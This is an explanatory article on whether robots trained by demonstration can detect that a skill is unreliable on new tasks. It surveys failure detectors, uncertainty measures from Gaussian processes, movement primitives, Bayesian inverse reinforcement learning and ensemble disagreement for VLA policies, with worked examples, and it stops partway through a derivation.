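# Can a robot detect when a skill learned from demonstration is unreliable in a new task or a different skill?

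## What would a robot have to know to call one of its skills unreliable?

Learning from demonstration, or imitation learning, is a way of programming a robot by example. A person performs a job many times, usually by steering the robot's arm remotely, while a computer records the camera images, joint positions and the person's movement commands. Engineers then train a neural network to produce the same commands from the same observations. The trained network, called a policy, turns what the robot currently observes into its next action. This method has produced the most striking results in general-purpose manipulation, as Agia (2026) recounts in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*. But even the best policies cover a small fraction of what everyday use would demand, and they remain sensitive to lighting, object shape and the wording of an instruction.

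Suppose a robot has learned to put a cup on a shelf from a hundred recordings, all with the same white cup, table and shelf. Putting that cup on that shelf is a task, which is one particular goal with its objects, scene and instruction. Picking things up and placing them is a skill, a type of behaviour that many tasks share. A rollout is a single complete attempt. To call the skill unreliable, the robot would need a number that is high when an attempt is going to fail and low when it is going to succeed, which ordinary training doesn't provide.

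### What the demonstrations leave out

During training, an optimiser adjusts the network's weights only to bring its output for each recorded observation close to what the person did. The recordings usually show only good attempts, with no examples of a cup slipping, and none of them pairs an observation with the answer "unknown". The trained network returns an action for any input, including a picture of a kitchen unlike any in the recordings.

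Small errors also do more harm here than in, say, sorting photographs, because every action changes the next observation. If the gripper drifts a centimetre outside the demonstrated paths, the next image differs a little from all the recorded ones, the next action is a little worse, and the gripper drifts further. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) considers a policy that picks a wrong action with probability ε in the situations the expert visited. The policy would make about Tε mistakes along the expert's own path of T steps, but it can make as many as T²ε when running by itself, because one early mistake may leave it in undemonstrated situations for the rest of the attempt. With 100 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, that is 0.1 expected mistakes on the expert's path and up to 10 when the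 policy runs by itself. The paper's DAgger algorithm asks the expert for the right action in situations that the policy itself got into, then retrains the policy on the enlarged set. The number of mistakes then grows roughly linearly with T if the expert can recover quickly from a mistake.

Robot actions are continuous quantities such as joint angles, which can make a learned skill's errors worse. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove that for some problems, any smooth policy with one fixed action per observation has a larger error during execution than on the expert's data, by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the task. This happens even in systems where disturbances die out by themselves. More complicated policies did better in their simulations. According to their theory, training on demonstrations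 that are spread widely enough also helps.

One such complication is the action chunk, a short sequence of future actions that the policy predicts at once. *Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware* (2023) brought the idea to robot imitation as a way to reduce compounding errors, because a policy that commits to k actions at a time makes only T/k decisions in a task of T steps. However, the robot does not react to new images until the chunk ends.

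Many current policies are vision-language-action models, or VLAs. To build one, engineers take a large network already trained on images and text from the internet and train it further on robot recordings from many tasks, so that one policy can follow many written instructions. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical design from the company Physical Intelligence. The model has about five billion parameters, of which 860 million form an "action expert", a smaller network that reads the internal state of the vision-language part and generates the action chunk.

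The action expert uses flow matching. It starts from random numbers and moves them in small steps towards a usable action chunk, with the network predicting the direction and speed of each step. It is trained on demonstrated chunks mixed with noise and learns which direction leads back to the demonstration. Different starting noise can produce different chunks, so if some demonstrators took the cup by the handle and others by the rim, the policy can produce either grasp instead of an average of the two that misses the cup.

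### Six ways for the job to change

The mildest change is a new position, such as the white cup standing further to the left than in any recording. A new object might be a taller cup with a thin handle. A new task can still use the old skill, as when someone asks the robot to put a vase on the shelf. A new combination joins parts that the robot learned separately: it has learned to put cups on shelves and plates in the sink, and is now told to put the cup in the sink. A new skill requires a type of movement that appears in none of the demonstrations, such as unscrewing the lid of a jar. The kitchen may also stay the same while engineers retrain the policy to wipe tables, which changes the weights the policy used to place the cup.

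*Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) bases a test on part of this ladder. It describes each simulated task by its skill, the kind of object it targets, the spatial relation, the landmark and the horizon, and calls the combination the task's signature. Holding out single tasks gives a mild shift, holding out a signature gives a larger one, and holding out a skill gives the largest.

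Retraining can make a skill unreliable, and a robot would not detect this by comparing its current camera image with the old demonstrations. *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (2026) reports an example on LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tabletop tasks. Adapting a policy directly to a set of training tasks generally raised success on those tasks but caused substantial forgetting on others. Refining the base policy's behaviour with a learned critic did not cause such forgetting, but brought much smaller gains when there were many training tasks.

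*A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (2025) separates visual changes, which alter the initial images, from semantic changes, which alter the instruction, and behavioural changes, which alter what an expert would do. New wallpaper is a purely visual change, while moving the cup is both visual and behavioural. A robot can look for visual and semantic changes in its own inputs. Behavioural changes are harder to recognise because the robot would have to know how an expert would act in the new situation, which is the knowledge in doubt.

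How much a policy's success rate falls depends heavily on the kind of change. *MESA* (Wilcox, Chang and colleagues, 2026) trained several policies in simulation and tested them on each kind of change separately. The strongest on average was π0.5, an earlier VLA from Physical Intelligence, fine-tuned on about 7,000 demonstrations for each type of robot. Its success rates were as follows.

| What differs from training | One-armed robot | Two-armed robot |
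|---|---|---|
| Only the layout and surrounding clutter | 62.8% | 68.7% |
| Position of the objects | 68.6% | 70.5% |
| Another object of a familiar kind | 55.4% | 48.1% |
| New combination of familiar steps | 46.7% | 37.5% |
| Kind of object never seen in training | 26.4% | 18.6% |

The apparent gain from moving the objects comes from the choice of tasks, since each row averages over a different set. On the tasks that Wilcox and colleagues could compare with and without a shift, policies generally did worse when either the position or the object was new. Not every controller shows the fall in the last row. A general language model that controlled the two-armed robot through software commands, with no training on the demonstrations, scored 41.2% on the familiar tasks and 52.4% on the unfamiliar kinds of object, although it was poor at handing objects from one arm to the other.

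*SAFE* (2025), a paper about a failure detector for VLAs, gives the usual figures for policies on physical robots, with success rates of up to 80–90% on seen tasks and 30–60% on unseen ones. In April 2026, Ai and colleagues reported success rates for π0.7 that were often above 90% on seen tasks and 60–80% on unseen tasks or unseen pairings of task and robot. The two sets of figures come from different tasks and robots, so comparing them gives only a rough measure of progress. Even at the newer rates, a robot fails at an unfamiliar task 20–40% of the time.

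### Unfamiliar, going to fail, failing now

People who ask whether a robot "knows its limits" may be asking whether it can tell that a situation is unfamiliar, that an attempt will fail, or that the current attempt is failing. Researchers use different evidence to answer each question, and the cup example shows that the answers can differ.

How familiar a scene looks is not a reliable guide to whether a skill will work. If a blue cup replaces the usual white one, a detector that compares images will treat the scene as new, but the same grasp still gets the cup onto the shelf. If the white cup is in its usual place but has a wet handle, the camera shows nothing unusual and the cup slips. A policy may also fail one time in ten on the very task it was taught, simply from lack of practice. *SAFE* argues against treating every unseen task as a failure, since a general-purpose policy will meet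 unseen tasks all the time and complete many of them. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (Römer, Seeliger and colleagues, 2026) also argues that, for modern policies, a shift in the observations is not by itself a reliable sign of coming failure.

An attempt that is going to fail is also different from one that is going wrong now. Suppose someone has fitted the shelf with a glass door. The attempt will fail, but for the first ten seconds the robot reaches, grasps and lifts correctly, so a monitor that looks for bad movements would detect nothing. In the opposite case, the gripper misses the handle five seconds in, closes on air, opens again and succeeds on the second try. Most evaluations would count an alarm during the miss as false because the rollout succeeded, though a person standing next to the robot might have welcomed it.

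Compounding errors connect the three. A rollout can begin in a familiar scene, but the policy's own errors can carry the robot into unfamiliar situations, so a favourable answer before the start may no longer hold halfway through.

### How a policy can be certain and wrong

Some demonstrators took the white cup by the handle and some by the rim. Nobody can predict from the image which grasp the next person would have chosen, and more recordings of the same mixed habit would not change that. This is aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from variation in the task or the demonstrations. The uncertainty is epistemic when the cup has a shape that no demonstrator ever handled, because the policy lacks knowledge that more demonstrations could supply. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) gives a general introduction to the distinction. A robot needs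 to measure the epistemic part to detect whether its training covers the task at hand.

Römer and colleagues use the standard definition. Imagine a set of policies that all fit the same demonstrations, and write H for entropy, a measure of how spread out a prediction is. Then

epistemic uncertainty = H(average prediction) − average of H(each single prediction).

Suppose there are four such policies and two possible grasps. For the white cup, every policy gives the handle and the rim a probability of one half each. The average prediction and each single prediction all have an entropy of 1 bit, so the difference is zero and all the uncertainty is aleatoric. For the strange cup, on which only a handle grasp works, two policies choose the handle with probability 1 and the other two choose the rim with probability 1. The average prediction again has an entropy of 1 bit, but each single prediction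 has an entropy of zero, so the difference is 1 bit and all the uncertainty is epistemic.

In the second case, each of the four policies is completely certain, but two are wrong. A robot normally has only one of them. Drawing many actions from it would not help the robot tell whether the policy is wrong, because the spread of actions within a fixed model mainly reflects aleatoric uncertainty, as *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) points out.

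A second reason is that the probability some VLAs assign to each action describes how well the movement matches what demonstrators did, not whether the cup will end up on the shelf. A robot can therefore keep producing confident actions after a missed grasp, which *CalVLA* (2026) attributes to training on demonstrated actions with no information about outcomes. Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, compared VLA confidence with task success and found that the two did not match. A well-calibrated policy would succeed in about 80% of the attempts to which it gave 80% confidence.

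Shortcuts make the problem worse. In *Embodied Interpretability*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) cite experiments in which VLAs kept producing similar movements after researchers completely masked the camera images. They suspect that such policies have memorised links between tasks and actions. They also measured how much π0.5 relied on irrelevant parts of the image, such as background and shadows. Across 41 simulated tasks, π0.5 tended to succeed less often on those where it relied more on these parts (a correlation of −0.77). If a policy's output barely depends on the cup, an unfamiliar cup may barely change that output or any confidence computed from it.

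### Keeping score of a detector

A failure detector updates a score throughout a rollout and raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. Here are ten invented attempts at the cup task, each twenty seconds long, with a threshold of 0.60.

| Rollout | Outcome | Mistake at | Highest score | Alarm at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | failure | 8 s | 0.95 | 6 s |
| B | failure | 5 s | 0.88 | 14 s |
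| C | failure | 12 s | 0.74 | 17 s |
| D | failure | 10 s | 0.41 | none |
| E | success | – | 0.67 | 9 s |
| F | success | – | 0.52 | none |
| G | success | – | 0.38 | none |
| H | success | – | 0.30 | none |
| I | success | – | 0.22 | none |
| J | success | – | 0.15 | none |

The detection rate is the share of failures with an alarm at any time, here three of four, or 75%. The false-alarm rate is the share of successes with an alarm, here one of six, or 17%. Both depend on the threshold. At 0.40, the detector would catch all four failures but interrupt two successful attempts. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly picked failure has a higher score than a randomly picked success, so it doesn't depend on the threshold. The failure scores higher in 22 of the table's 24 such pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.92, where 0.5 is guessing and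 1 is perfect.

The detector in the table has an AUROC of 0.92, but its alarm came before the mistake in only one of the four failures. For B it came nine seconds late, when the cup may already have broken. Podolinsky and colleagues criticise the field on this point. They count a detection as early only if it comes no later than the failure time, which they define as the first moment when the responsible mistake is apparent or, failing that, when a human operator would take over. By that definition, the detector's early detection rate is 25%. They sum up a detector's performance as its average early detection rate over false-alarm rates from zero to 40%, because, they argue, nobody would deploy one that interrupts more than 40% of successes.

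How much to trust an alarm also depends on how often the policy fails. In the table, three alarms in four are genuine. If the policy failed only 5% of the time, as it might on a familiar task, about one alarm in five would be genuine at the same detection and false-alarm rates. An alarm is therefore more likely to be genuine on a harder task, provided that the two rates stay the same. Engineers commonly set the threshold by applying conformal prediction to past rollouts, which bounds the false-alarm rate as long as new rollouts resemble the old ones.

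In papers on failure detectors, an "unseen" task is commonly one whose rollouts the detector did not train on, though the policy may have trained on the task. In one set of tests, *SAFE* withheld three of ten LIBERO tasks from the detector, but it monitored policies that their developers had already fine-tuned on LIBERO. Good results in such tests show that signs of failure carry over from one task to another, but not that the detector would work on a task the policy has never learned, such as unscrewing a jar lid. Conversely, engineers can run a policy on tasks it was never taught, record its many failures and train a detector on them.

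It is getting harder to tell whether a policy has seen a task before. Ai and colleagues chose some test tasks because they had not deliberately collected data for them, but acknowledge that their training set has so many scenes and behaviours that they cannot say definitively which tasks are new to π0.7.

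## How do simple motion models show that a new task lies outside their demonstrations?

If a robot learned one movement from five demonstrations, engineers can list all of its training data, which nobody can do for π0.7. They can record the path of each demonstration and calculate how much it reveals about a new goal. The calculation is exact for some models, which makes it easy to see what a measure of missing data includes and leaves out.

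### How a recorded movement reaches a new goal

A movement primitive is an adjustable model of one basic motion, such as reaching for a cup. Gutierrez, Cloud and Beksi (2026), in *Movement Primitives in Robotics*, survey more than 700 papers on such models from nearly three decades. One widely studied kind, the dynamic movement primitive, needs only a single demonstration. It treats each coordinate of the arm as a weight on a damped spring that pulls towards the goal, and adds a learned force that reproduces the shape of the demonstration:

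τ · dv/dt = a[b(g − x) − v] + (g − x₀) · f(s).

Here x is the current position, v the velocity (scaled by the duration τ), x₀ the start and g the goal. The constants a and b set the stiffness and damping. The force f depends on s, a clock that runs down to zero during the movement, so the force fades and the spring brings the arm to rest at the goal. To adapt the movement, the robot sets g to a new goal.

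Because the factor (g − x₀) multiplies the force, the whole path scales with the difference between goal and start. Suppose a demonstrator lifts the cup 20 cm to clear a box and sets it down 5 cm above its starting height. For a shelf 10 cm above the start, the lift doubles to 40 cm. For a shelf 5 cm below the start, the lift becomes a 20 cm dip, which could drive the cup into the table. Gutierrez and colleagues describe later versions that remove this factor from the force, but those also produce a path for every goal. *Active Incremental Learning of Robot Movement Primitives* (Maeda, Ewerton and colleagues, 2017) points out that a dynamic movement primitive can reach any goal but doesn't indicate how far the goal can move before the robot needs another demonstration.

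### Putting a number on missing data

A Gaussian process, a type of statistical model, can indicate that a new task lies outside the demonstrations. It predicts the motion for a new situation z from demonstrations in known situations Z, assuming that similar situations call for similar motions. A function called the kernel, k(z, z′), measures the similarity of two situations. With a Gaussian kernel of unit width, k(z, z′) = exp(−(z − z′)²/2), the similarity is 1 for identical situations, 0.61 for situations one unit apart and 0.01 for situations three units apart.

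Take a single demonstration at Z, and let the robot predict one coordinate of the new motion as w times what the demonstrator did. If λ is the noise in the demonstration, the expected squared error of this prediction is

k(z,z) − 2w · k(z,Z) + w²[k(Z,Z) + λ].

The error is smallest when w = k(z,Z) / [k(Z,Z) + λ]. Putting this weight back into the expression leaves k(z,z) − k(z,Z)² / [k(Z,Z) + λ]. For several demonstrations, the same steps give the general formula

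u(z) = k(z,z) − k(z,Z)(K + λI)⁻¹k(Z,z),

where K holds the similarity between every pair of demonstrations and I is the identity matrix. The first term is the uncertainty before anyone has demonstrated anything. The second is the amount that the demonstrations remove, and the matrix inverse keeps two nearly identical demonstrations from counting twice.

With one demonstration at z = 0 and λ = 0.01, the formula gives these values.

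| New situation | Similarity to the demonstration | Uncertainty u |
|---|---|---|
| z = 0 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| z = 1 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| z = 2 | 0.14 | 0.98 |
| z = 3 | 0.01 | nearly 1 |

A second demonstration at z = 2 would lower u at z = 1 from 0.64 to 0.36. With only the first demonstration, changing the assumption about similarity by using a kernel three units wide would lower it further, to 0.11. If z is the height of the shelf, the kernel's width expresses how quickly the right motion changes with height. An engineer has to assume this width or estimate it from the few demonstrations available.

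The formula for u does not include the demonstrated motions, so u measures how much relevant data the robot has, not whether the motion will succeed. Once the kernel and λ are fixed, u is the same whether the demonstrator placed the cup neatly or dropped it. If a second person demonstrates at z = 0, u there falls from 0.010 to 0.005, even if they move in the opposite direction and contradict the first demonstration. At z = 3, u is nearly 1, but the old motion may still work.

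The uncertainty u also depends only on what z describes. If z is the height of the shelf, a wet handle leaves u unchanged. If someone put a closed jar at the demonstrated height and asked the robot to unscrew it, u would still be 0.01, even though the robot has never learned to unscrew anything.

### Asking for the missing demonstration

*Confidence-Based Robot Policy Learning from Demonstration* (Chernova, 2009) used similar evidence before Maeda and colleagues did. Its robot paused and asked its teacher for help when a state was unfamiliar or ambiguous. A state counted as unfamiliar if its distance to the nearest demonstrated state was more than three times the typical distance between a demonstrated state and its own nearest neighbour. In ambiguous states, the teacher had chosen different actions in similar situations, so the classifier that picked the robot's action had low confidence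 in its choice.

Chernova tested familiarity and confidence separately because confidence is a poor measure of familiarity. If the demonstrated states form a ring, many classifiers are most confident in the empty middle, far from any data. A single confidence threshold can make the robot ask needless questions about actions that are easy to tell apart while missing errors elsewhere, so Chernova calculated a threshold for each boundary between actions, based on the classifier's confidence when it made mistakes there.

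In one experiment, a Sony AIBO robot dog learned to navigate a small maze, using three distance readings to choose among four movements. It stopped asking for demonstrations after receiving 53 over five laps, then completed ten more laps correctly on its own. A reinforcement learning method, which learns by trial and error, needed 275 steps on average, even with simplified sensor readings. The robot was taught and tested in the same maze, so the experiment shows that it stops asking for help on a familiar task, but not how it would respond to a different one.

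*Interactive Policy Learning through Confidence-Based Autonomy* (Chernova and Veloso, 2009) describes the full method, which also lets the teacher correct the robot when it makes a mistake without first asking for help.

Maeda and colleagues applied the Gaussian-process formula to movement primitives by using the goal position as z. For each new goal, their robot predicted a path and calculated the uncertainty at every time step in all three directions, then averaged it along the path. If the result was under 9 cm, the robot used the predicted path in a dynamic movement primitive, which corrected the end so that the hand would reach the goal exactly. Otherwise the robot asked for a demonstration. The researchers chose the 9 cm threshold by trial.

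In the first test, a seven-jointed arm had to reach ten objects, including tools, screws and plates on a shelf. After each demonstration, it recalculated its uncertainty for all ten and requested a demonstration for the most uncertain one. Five demonstrations brought every object under the threshold, whichever came first. Choosing objects at random left much more uncertainty after the same number of demonstrations. In one run, the three screws needed no demonstrations of their own because those for neighbouring objects reduced their uncertainty enough. In another test, the arm started with six demonstrations and received 18 new goals. Its uncertainty was under the threshold for 11, and it asked for help with the other seven. The volume enclosed by its paths grew from 0.036 to 0.303 cubic metres.

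Maeda and colleagues measured uncertainty, but did not report how often the hand arrived safely or could grasp the object. With a fixed kernel, an added demonstration can never raise u, so a fall in uncertainty is by itself weak evidence that the robot has become better at the job. The robot also had no information about obstacles. It curved around a table in one test only because the demonstrators had done so, and a new box in its path would not have changed u. They suggest using the learned movements on a second set of objects in other places, but did not test this.

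*Active Learning of Probabilistic Movement Primitives* (Conkey, 2019) gives more direct evidence about performance. A probabilistic movement primitive stores a distribution of paths instead of a single path. The method chooses which task the robot should ask about next, using a distance that accounts for the spread of the existing demonstrations. In grasping experiments with a real arm, this gave better generalisation from fewer demonstrations than choosing tasks at random. If a new demonstration is too different from the old ones, the method starts a new primitive, so it can recognise that a different movement is necessary, but only after someone has demonstrated it.

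### Going soft where data is missing

A robot can also use uncertainty to decide how firmly to move. It helps to know whether the uncertainty is aleatoric, as when people carried the cup along many paths that all worked, or epistemic, as when nobody has carried a cup there. *Uncertainty-Aware Imitation Learning using Kernelized Movement Primitives* (Silvério, Huang and colleagues, 2019) captures both in one model. It replaces the constant noise λI in the formula above with a matrix that records how much the demonstrations varied at each point of the movement. Near the demonstrations, the predicted variance then follows the variation between people, and the researchers prove that it approaches a fixed maximum far from them.

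The maximum depends on the height of the kernel, a scaling constant and the number of points the engineer samples from the demonstrations, so it is not a probability of failure. In the robot experiments it was 500, and sampling twice as many points would have made it 1,000.

Their robot learned from seven demonstrations to meet a person's hand and receive a paint roller, with the hand's position as z. When the researchers queried the model at hand positions up to a metre outside the demonstrations, the variance rose and the arm's stiffness fell towards zero, so that the arm would give way if pushed. The rate of this change depended on the width of the kernel. A second model learned painting strokes from five demonstrations. The robot combined the two models' commands, giving more weight to the one with less variance. In a run of about two minutes, the handover model controlled the arm while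 the person passed the roller, and the painting model controlled it at the board. In between, both variances were high and the arm's stiffness dropped.

Softening the arm is a sensible response to missing data because a soft arm is less likely to hurt someone. The robot can do this without predicting whether the motion would fail, and Silvério and colleagues gave no success rates. The model's variance also combines uncertainty from missing data with variation between demonstrations. At the start of the handover, the demonstrations varied so much that the variance was high even where the robot had data. The researchers suggest choosing the settings so that missing data produces a much higher variance than any plausible variation between demonstrations.

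*Fast Non-Parametric Heteroscedastic Imitation Learning With Geometric Priors* (Mühlbauer, Sachtler and colleagues, 2026) presents a version of kernelized movement primitives that handles large changes of orientation as well as position, and adapts a path to new intermediate points in under 3 milliseconds. It can also calculate a separate uncertainty for each direction of movement. In a two-dimensional example, when a point has drifted sideways from the demonstrated path, the uncertainty is mainly in its sideways motion, so a corrective controller can push it back while it continues forwards. With one shared uncertainty, the correction dominated and sometimes pointed slightly backwards.

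The model's uncertainty also depends on the choice of input, z. Many primitives, including several in that study, use time as their input. To adapt one to a moved object, the robot attaches the learned path to the object. According to the model's equations, shifting the object then leaves the path's uncertainty unchanged, and turning the object only turns the uncertainty with it. The path therefore has the same low uncertainty whether the object is a centimetre or a metre from its demonstrated place. In *Sequentially Teaching Sequential Tasks (ST)^2* (2025), the Gaussian process takes both the robot's state and time as input, so the variance can rise when something knocks the arm off its path. To get a warning when the goal is far from the demonstrated ones, engineers need to include the goal in z, as Maeda and colleagues did.

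### Changes in weight and in the camera image

Some changes are invisible in a single observation. A heavier cup can look exactly like a light one until the arm starts to lift it. Thakur, van Hoof and colleagues (2019), in *Uncertainty Aware Learning from Demonstrations in Multiple Contexts using Bayesian Neural Networks*, gave the policy a short history of states, actions and rewards, from which the network could infer such hidden properties. In a Bayesian neural network, each weight is a probability distribution instead of a fixed number. The program draws several sets of weights, calculates an action with each, and uses the spread of the actions as the uncertainty. (An ensemble is similar, but consists of several separately trained networks.)

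The researchers varied the masses and lengths of a robot's parts, which they called the context. They trained a policy with one weight, then attached different weights to the pole of a real pendulum that a motor had to swing up and balance. Across the weights, higher uncertainty went with lower reward. This is more direct evidence than a falling u, because it compares uncertainty with how well the policy performed.

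In simulations of two walking or swimming robots, the policy then requested demonstrations when its smoothed uncertainty exceeded a multiple of the average over the contexts it had already learned. It earned nearly as much reward as a policy that requested demonstrations in every context, with fewer requests. Lowering the threshold led to more requests but little extra reward. The demonstrations came from automatic controllers optimised for each context, not from people. More importantly, the skill never changed. A pendulum with a heavier pole is a new version of the same skill, so these results do not show how uncertain the policy would be when faced with a different one.

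Thakur and colleagues also found that the exact method, a Gaussian process, matched the neural network on a simple problem with few inputs, but did worse as the history grew from 6 numbers to 18, and failed on the larger simulated robots. A camera image contains thousands of numbers, so one remedy is to compress the image before calculating the variance. Researchers have since applied the same idea to the internal representations of VLAs.

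Vanc, Franzese and colleagues (2024), in *ILeSiA*, a system whose journal version appeared in 2025, compress images in this way to let a robot ask about unfamiliar camera views. The robot starts with one fault-free demonstration and replays the recorded path relative to the object, with a camera near its gripper. A neural network reduces each small greyscale image to 12 numbers, to which the system adds the time since the start of the movement. A Gaussian process then predicts a risk from images that carry the label 0 for safe or 1 for risky, and the score is

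risk = predicted label + standard deviation, limited to the range from 0 to 1.

The second term matters because the predicted label tends to 0, the value for "safe", far from all labelled images. The standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, rises there and pushes the score up. If the score exceeds 0.5, the robot pauses and a supervisor decides whether the scene is safe. That decision is added to the training data. Because a model trained only on safe images from the single demonstration would label everything safe, Vanc and colleagues also include plain black and white images labelled "risky" from the start.

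The tests covered picking up a peg, placing it and opening a small door. They took place after the first demonstration and 4 to 10 further training runs per skill, most of which contained deliberate faults. An ordinary neural network did almost as well as the Gaussian process on types of fault that the supervisor had already labelled. The gap was wider on new types, such as a human hand or tangled cables in view.

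| Correct on new types of fault | Gaussian process | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|
| Picking up the peg | 84.2% | 39.5% |
| Opening the door | 92.3% | 28.2% |
| Placing the peg | 73.9% | 52.1% |

Across all 100 samples, the Gaussian process got 85 right and the ordinary network got 38. The result supports using variance to detect things that do not belong in a familiar scene. All the tests used skills the robot had learned, in a laboratory with steady lighting.

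The compression is also a weak point. In one run, the network's reconstruction of the image left out the peg, which caused a false alarm. When the network compressed images to 12 numbers, it tended to blur details such as the peg's rotation, which determines whether the grasp works. With more than 16 numbers, the uncertainty was high even for images that closely resembled the training data.

### Enough demonstrations for which purpose?

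A robot could instead assess whether its demonstrations are enough for it to do the job well. *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Trinh, Chen and Brown, 2024) approaches this by working out what the demonstrator was trying to achieve. Inverse reinforcement learning uses a person's actions to infer a reward function, a rule that scores each state. The Bayesian form considers many candidate reward functions and gives more probability to those under which the demonstrated actions look good, while allowing for occasional mistakes by the demonstrator.

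Trinh and colleagues define sufficiency in two ways. The first uses regret, which is how much worse the robot's policy does than the best possible one:

regret = (value of best policy − value of robot's policy) / (value of best policy − value of random policy).

A regret of 0 means the robot does as well as possible, and 1 means it does no better than acting at random. The demonstrations are sufficient if, with a chosen confidence such as 95%, the regret is below a chosen limit. Under the second definition, the policy must beat an existing one by a chosen percentage, again with high confidence. This definition suits a robot that already has a safe but mediocre policy.

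The robot cannot calculate its true regret because it does not know the true reward function. Instead, it draws many candidate reward functions according to their probability and calculates its regret under each. For 95% confidence, it uses a value slightly above the 95th percentile as its bound, to allow for the limited number of draws. If the bound is under the limit, the robot stops asking for demonstrations. In a small grid world, the bound was close to zero after five or six demonstrations. Earlier methods with similar guarantees would have needed more than 1.6 million demonstrations to bring the regret below 0.1.

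In a user study, 11 people taught a simulated agent in a grid world and a driving game. The researchers compared their bound with two simpler rules, which were to stop when the policy no longer changes or when it matches some demonstrations held back for checking. Participants rated the final policies from 1 to 5 without knowing which rule was used.

| | Regret bound | Policy stops changing | Matches held-back examples |
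|---|---|---|---|
| Grid world: states demonstrated | 22% | 45% | 64% |
| Grid world: rating | 4.31 | 3.47 | 4.00 |
| Driving: states demonstrated | 25% | 69% | 60% |
| Driving: rating | 4.15 | 3.00 | 4.00 |

The reduction in demonstrations was statistically significant in both games, but the differences in ratings were not. Participants' demonstrations were mistaken 14% of the time in the grid world and 8% of the time in the driving game. The method also assumes that the robot and the person describe the world with the same features, and that the robot can compute a good policy for any given reward function. These conditions are much easier to meet in a grid world than with an arm that works from camera images.

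The regret bound comes closest of these measures to predicting performance, but it applies only to the reward function behind the demonstrations. Suppose people taught the robot to carry cups quickly, and it learned a fast path that tilts the cup. Under the reward for speed, this path is worth 10, a slow and level path 6, and random movement 0. The fast path has no regret, and with enough demonstrations the bound will be close to zero. If the cup is then filled with hot tea, the reward changes. The fast path is now worth 2, the level path 10 and random movement still 0, so the regret is 0.8. The robot's bound stays close to zero because every candidate reward function still comes from the old demonstrations. The robot would need the new reward function or demonstrations of the new task to find out that the old policy is no longer good enough.

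## Can disagreement between policies show what the demonstrations did not teach?

The Gaussian-process formula gives the uncertainty from missing data directly, but a VLA has no such formula. Engineers can instead estimate this uncertainty by training an ensemble, such as two copies of the policy, on the same demonstrations and measuring how much the copies disagree.

### Why copies of a policy drift apart

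Training corrects both policies whenever their output differs from the demonstrator's actions. Where demonstrations are dense, both policies end up close to the demonstrator and therefore to each other. Far from the demonstrations, nothing corrects them, so their output depends on arbitrary factors such as the starting weights and the order of the training examples. *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies* (Keller, Bloße and colleagues, 2026) describes disagreement as an indirect signal of how well the demonstrations cover a situation. It is indirect because two policies can also agree where they have no data.

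Disagreement between policies is different from a wide spread of actions within one policy. In an invented example, policies A and B each choose where the gripper closes, measured sideways from the centre of a cup. Demonstrators took the white cup by the handle on the left as often as by the rim on the right, and both policies learned this mixture. The demonstrations did not include the strange cup.

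| | White cup | Strange cup |
|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 4 cm left or 4 cm right, equally often | 4 cm left, give or take 0.5 cm |
| Policy B | 4 cm left or 4 cm right, equally often | 4 cm right, give or take 0.5 cm |
| Standard deviation within each policy | 4 cm | 0.5 cm |
| Gap between the policies' averages | 0 cm | 8 cm |

An engineer who measured only policy A's spread would conclude that the robot was eight times as uncertain about the white cup, which it knows, as about the strange one. The entropy difference that defines epistemic uncertainty is zero for the white cup and positive for the strange one, so it correctly ranks the strange cup as more uncertain.

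The gap between averages works in this table but not in general. A policy that always reached for the centre of the white cup would have the same average as A but would miss both the handle and the rim. A reliable measure has to compare the full action distributions.

### From disagreement to a score

Römer and colleagues derive such a measure for flow-matching policies and call it velocity-field disagreement (VFD). They begin with the entropy difference, which is also the mutual information between the action and the policy's weights. It measures how much we can learn from an observed action about which policy produced it. We can tell whether A or B was in control from a grasp of the strange cup, but not from a grasp of the white cup.

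Mutual information can also be written as an average of Kullback–Leibler divergences, one from each policy to the average prediction. The divergence from a distribution p to a distribution q is

D(p‖q) = average of log[p(x)/q(x)] over actions x drawn from p.

It is zero if p and q are identical and large if p often produces actions that are very unlikely under q.

The average prediction is awkward to calculate, so the second step compares the policies in pairs. The average divergence over all pairs is never smaller than the mutual information, but it can be far larger. If the positions for the strange cup follow normal distributions, the divergence between A and B is 8²/(2 × 0.5²) = 128 in each direction. Each policy's divergence from itself is zero, so the average over all four pairs is 64, while the mutual information for two policies cannot exceed log 2, or 0.69. The pairwise average can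 therefore rank situations by disagreement, but it does not measure how much knowledge is missing.

Calculating even one divergence directly would require the probability of every sampled action chunk, which is slow for a large flow-matching network. The third step avoids this with an identity:

D(p₁‖p₂) = ∫₀¹ s/(1 − s) · E‖u₁(x) − u₂(x)‖² ds.

Here s is the flow time, which runs from 0 for pure noise to 1 for a finished action chunk. The unfinished chunk x lies on a path generated by the first policy, and E is the average over such chunks. The first policy would move x with velocity u₁, and the second with velocity u₂.

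Both policies start from the same noise, so the divergence is zero at s = 0, and its final value is the total of its growth as noise turns into actions. The growth rate is the average of (u₁ − u₂) · (∇log p₁ − ∇log p₂), where ∇log p is the gradient of the log-probability. With the straight paths that flow matching commonly uses, ∇log p = (s·u − x)/(1 − s). The x terms cancel when the gradients are subtracted, leaving s/(1 − s) times (u₁ − u₂), so the growth rate becomes the weighted square in the identity. The result is exact for the true velocities, which trained networks only approximate.

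The last step turns the integral into a score:

VFD = average of (1/N) · Σ s/(1 − s) · ‖v₁(x) − v₂(x)‖².

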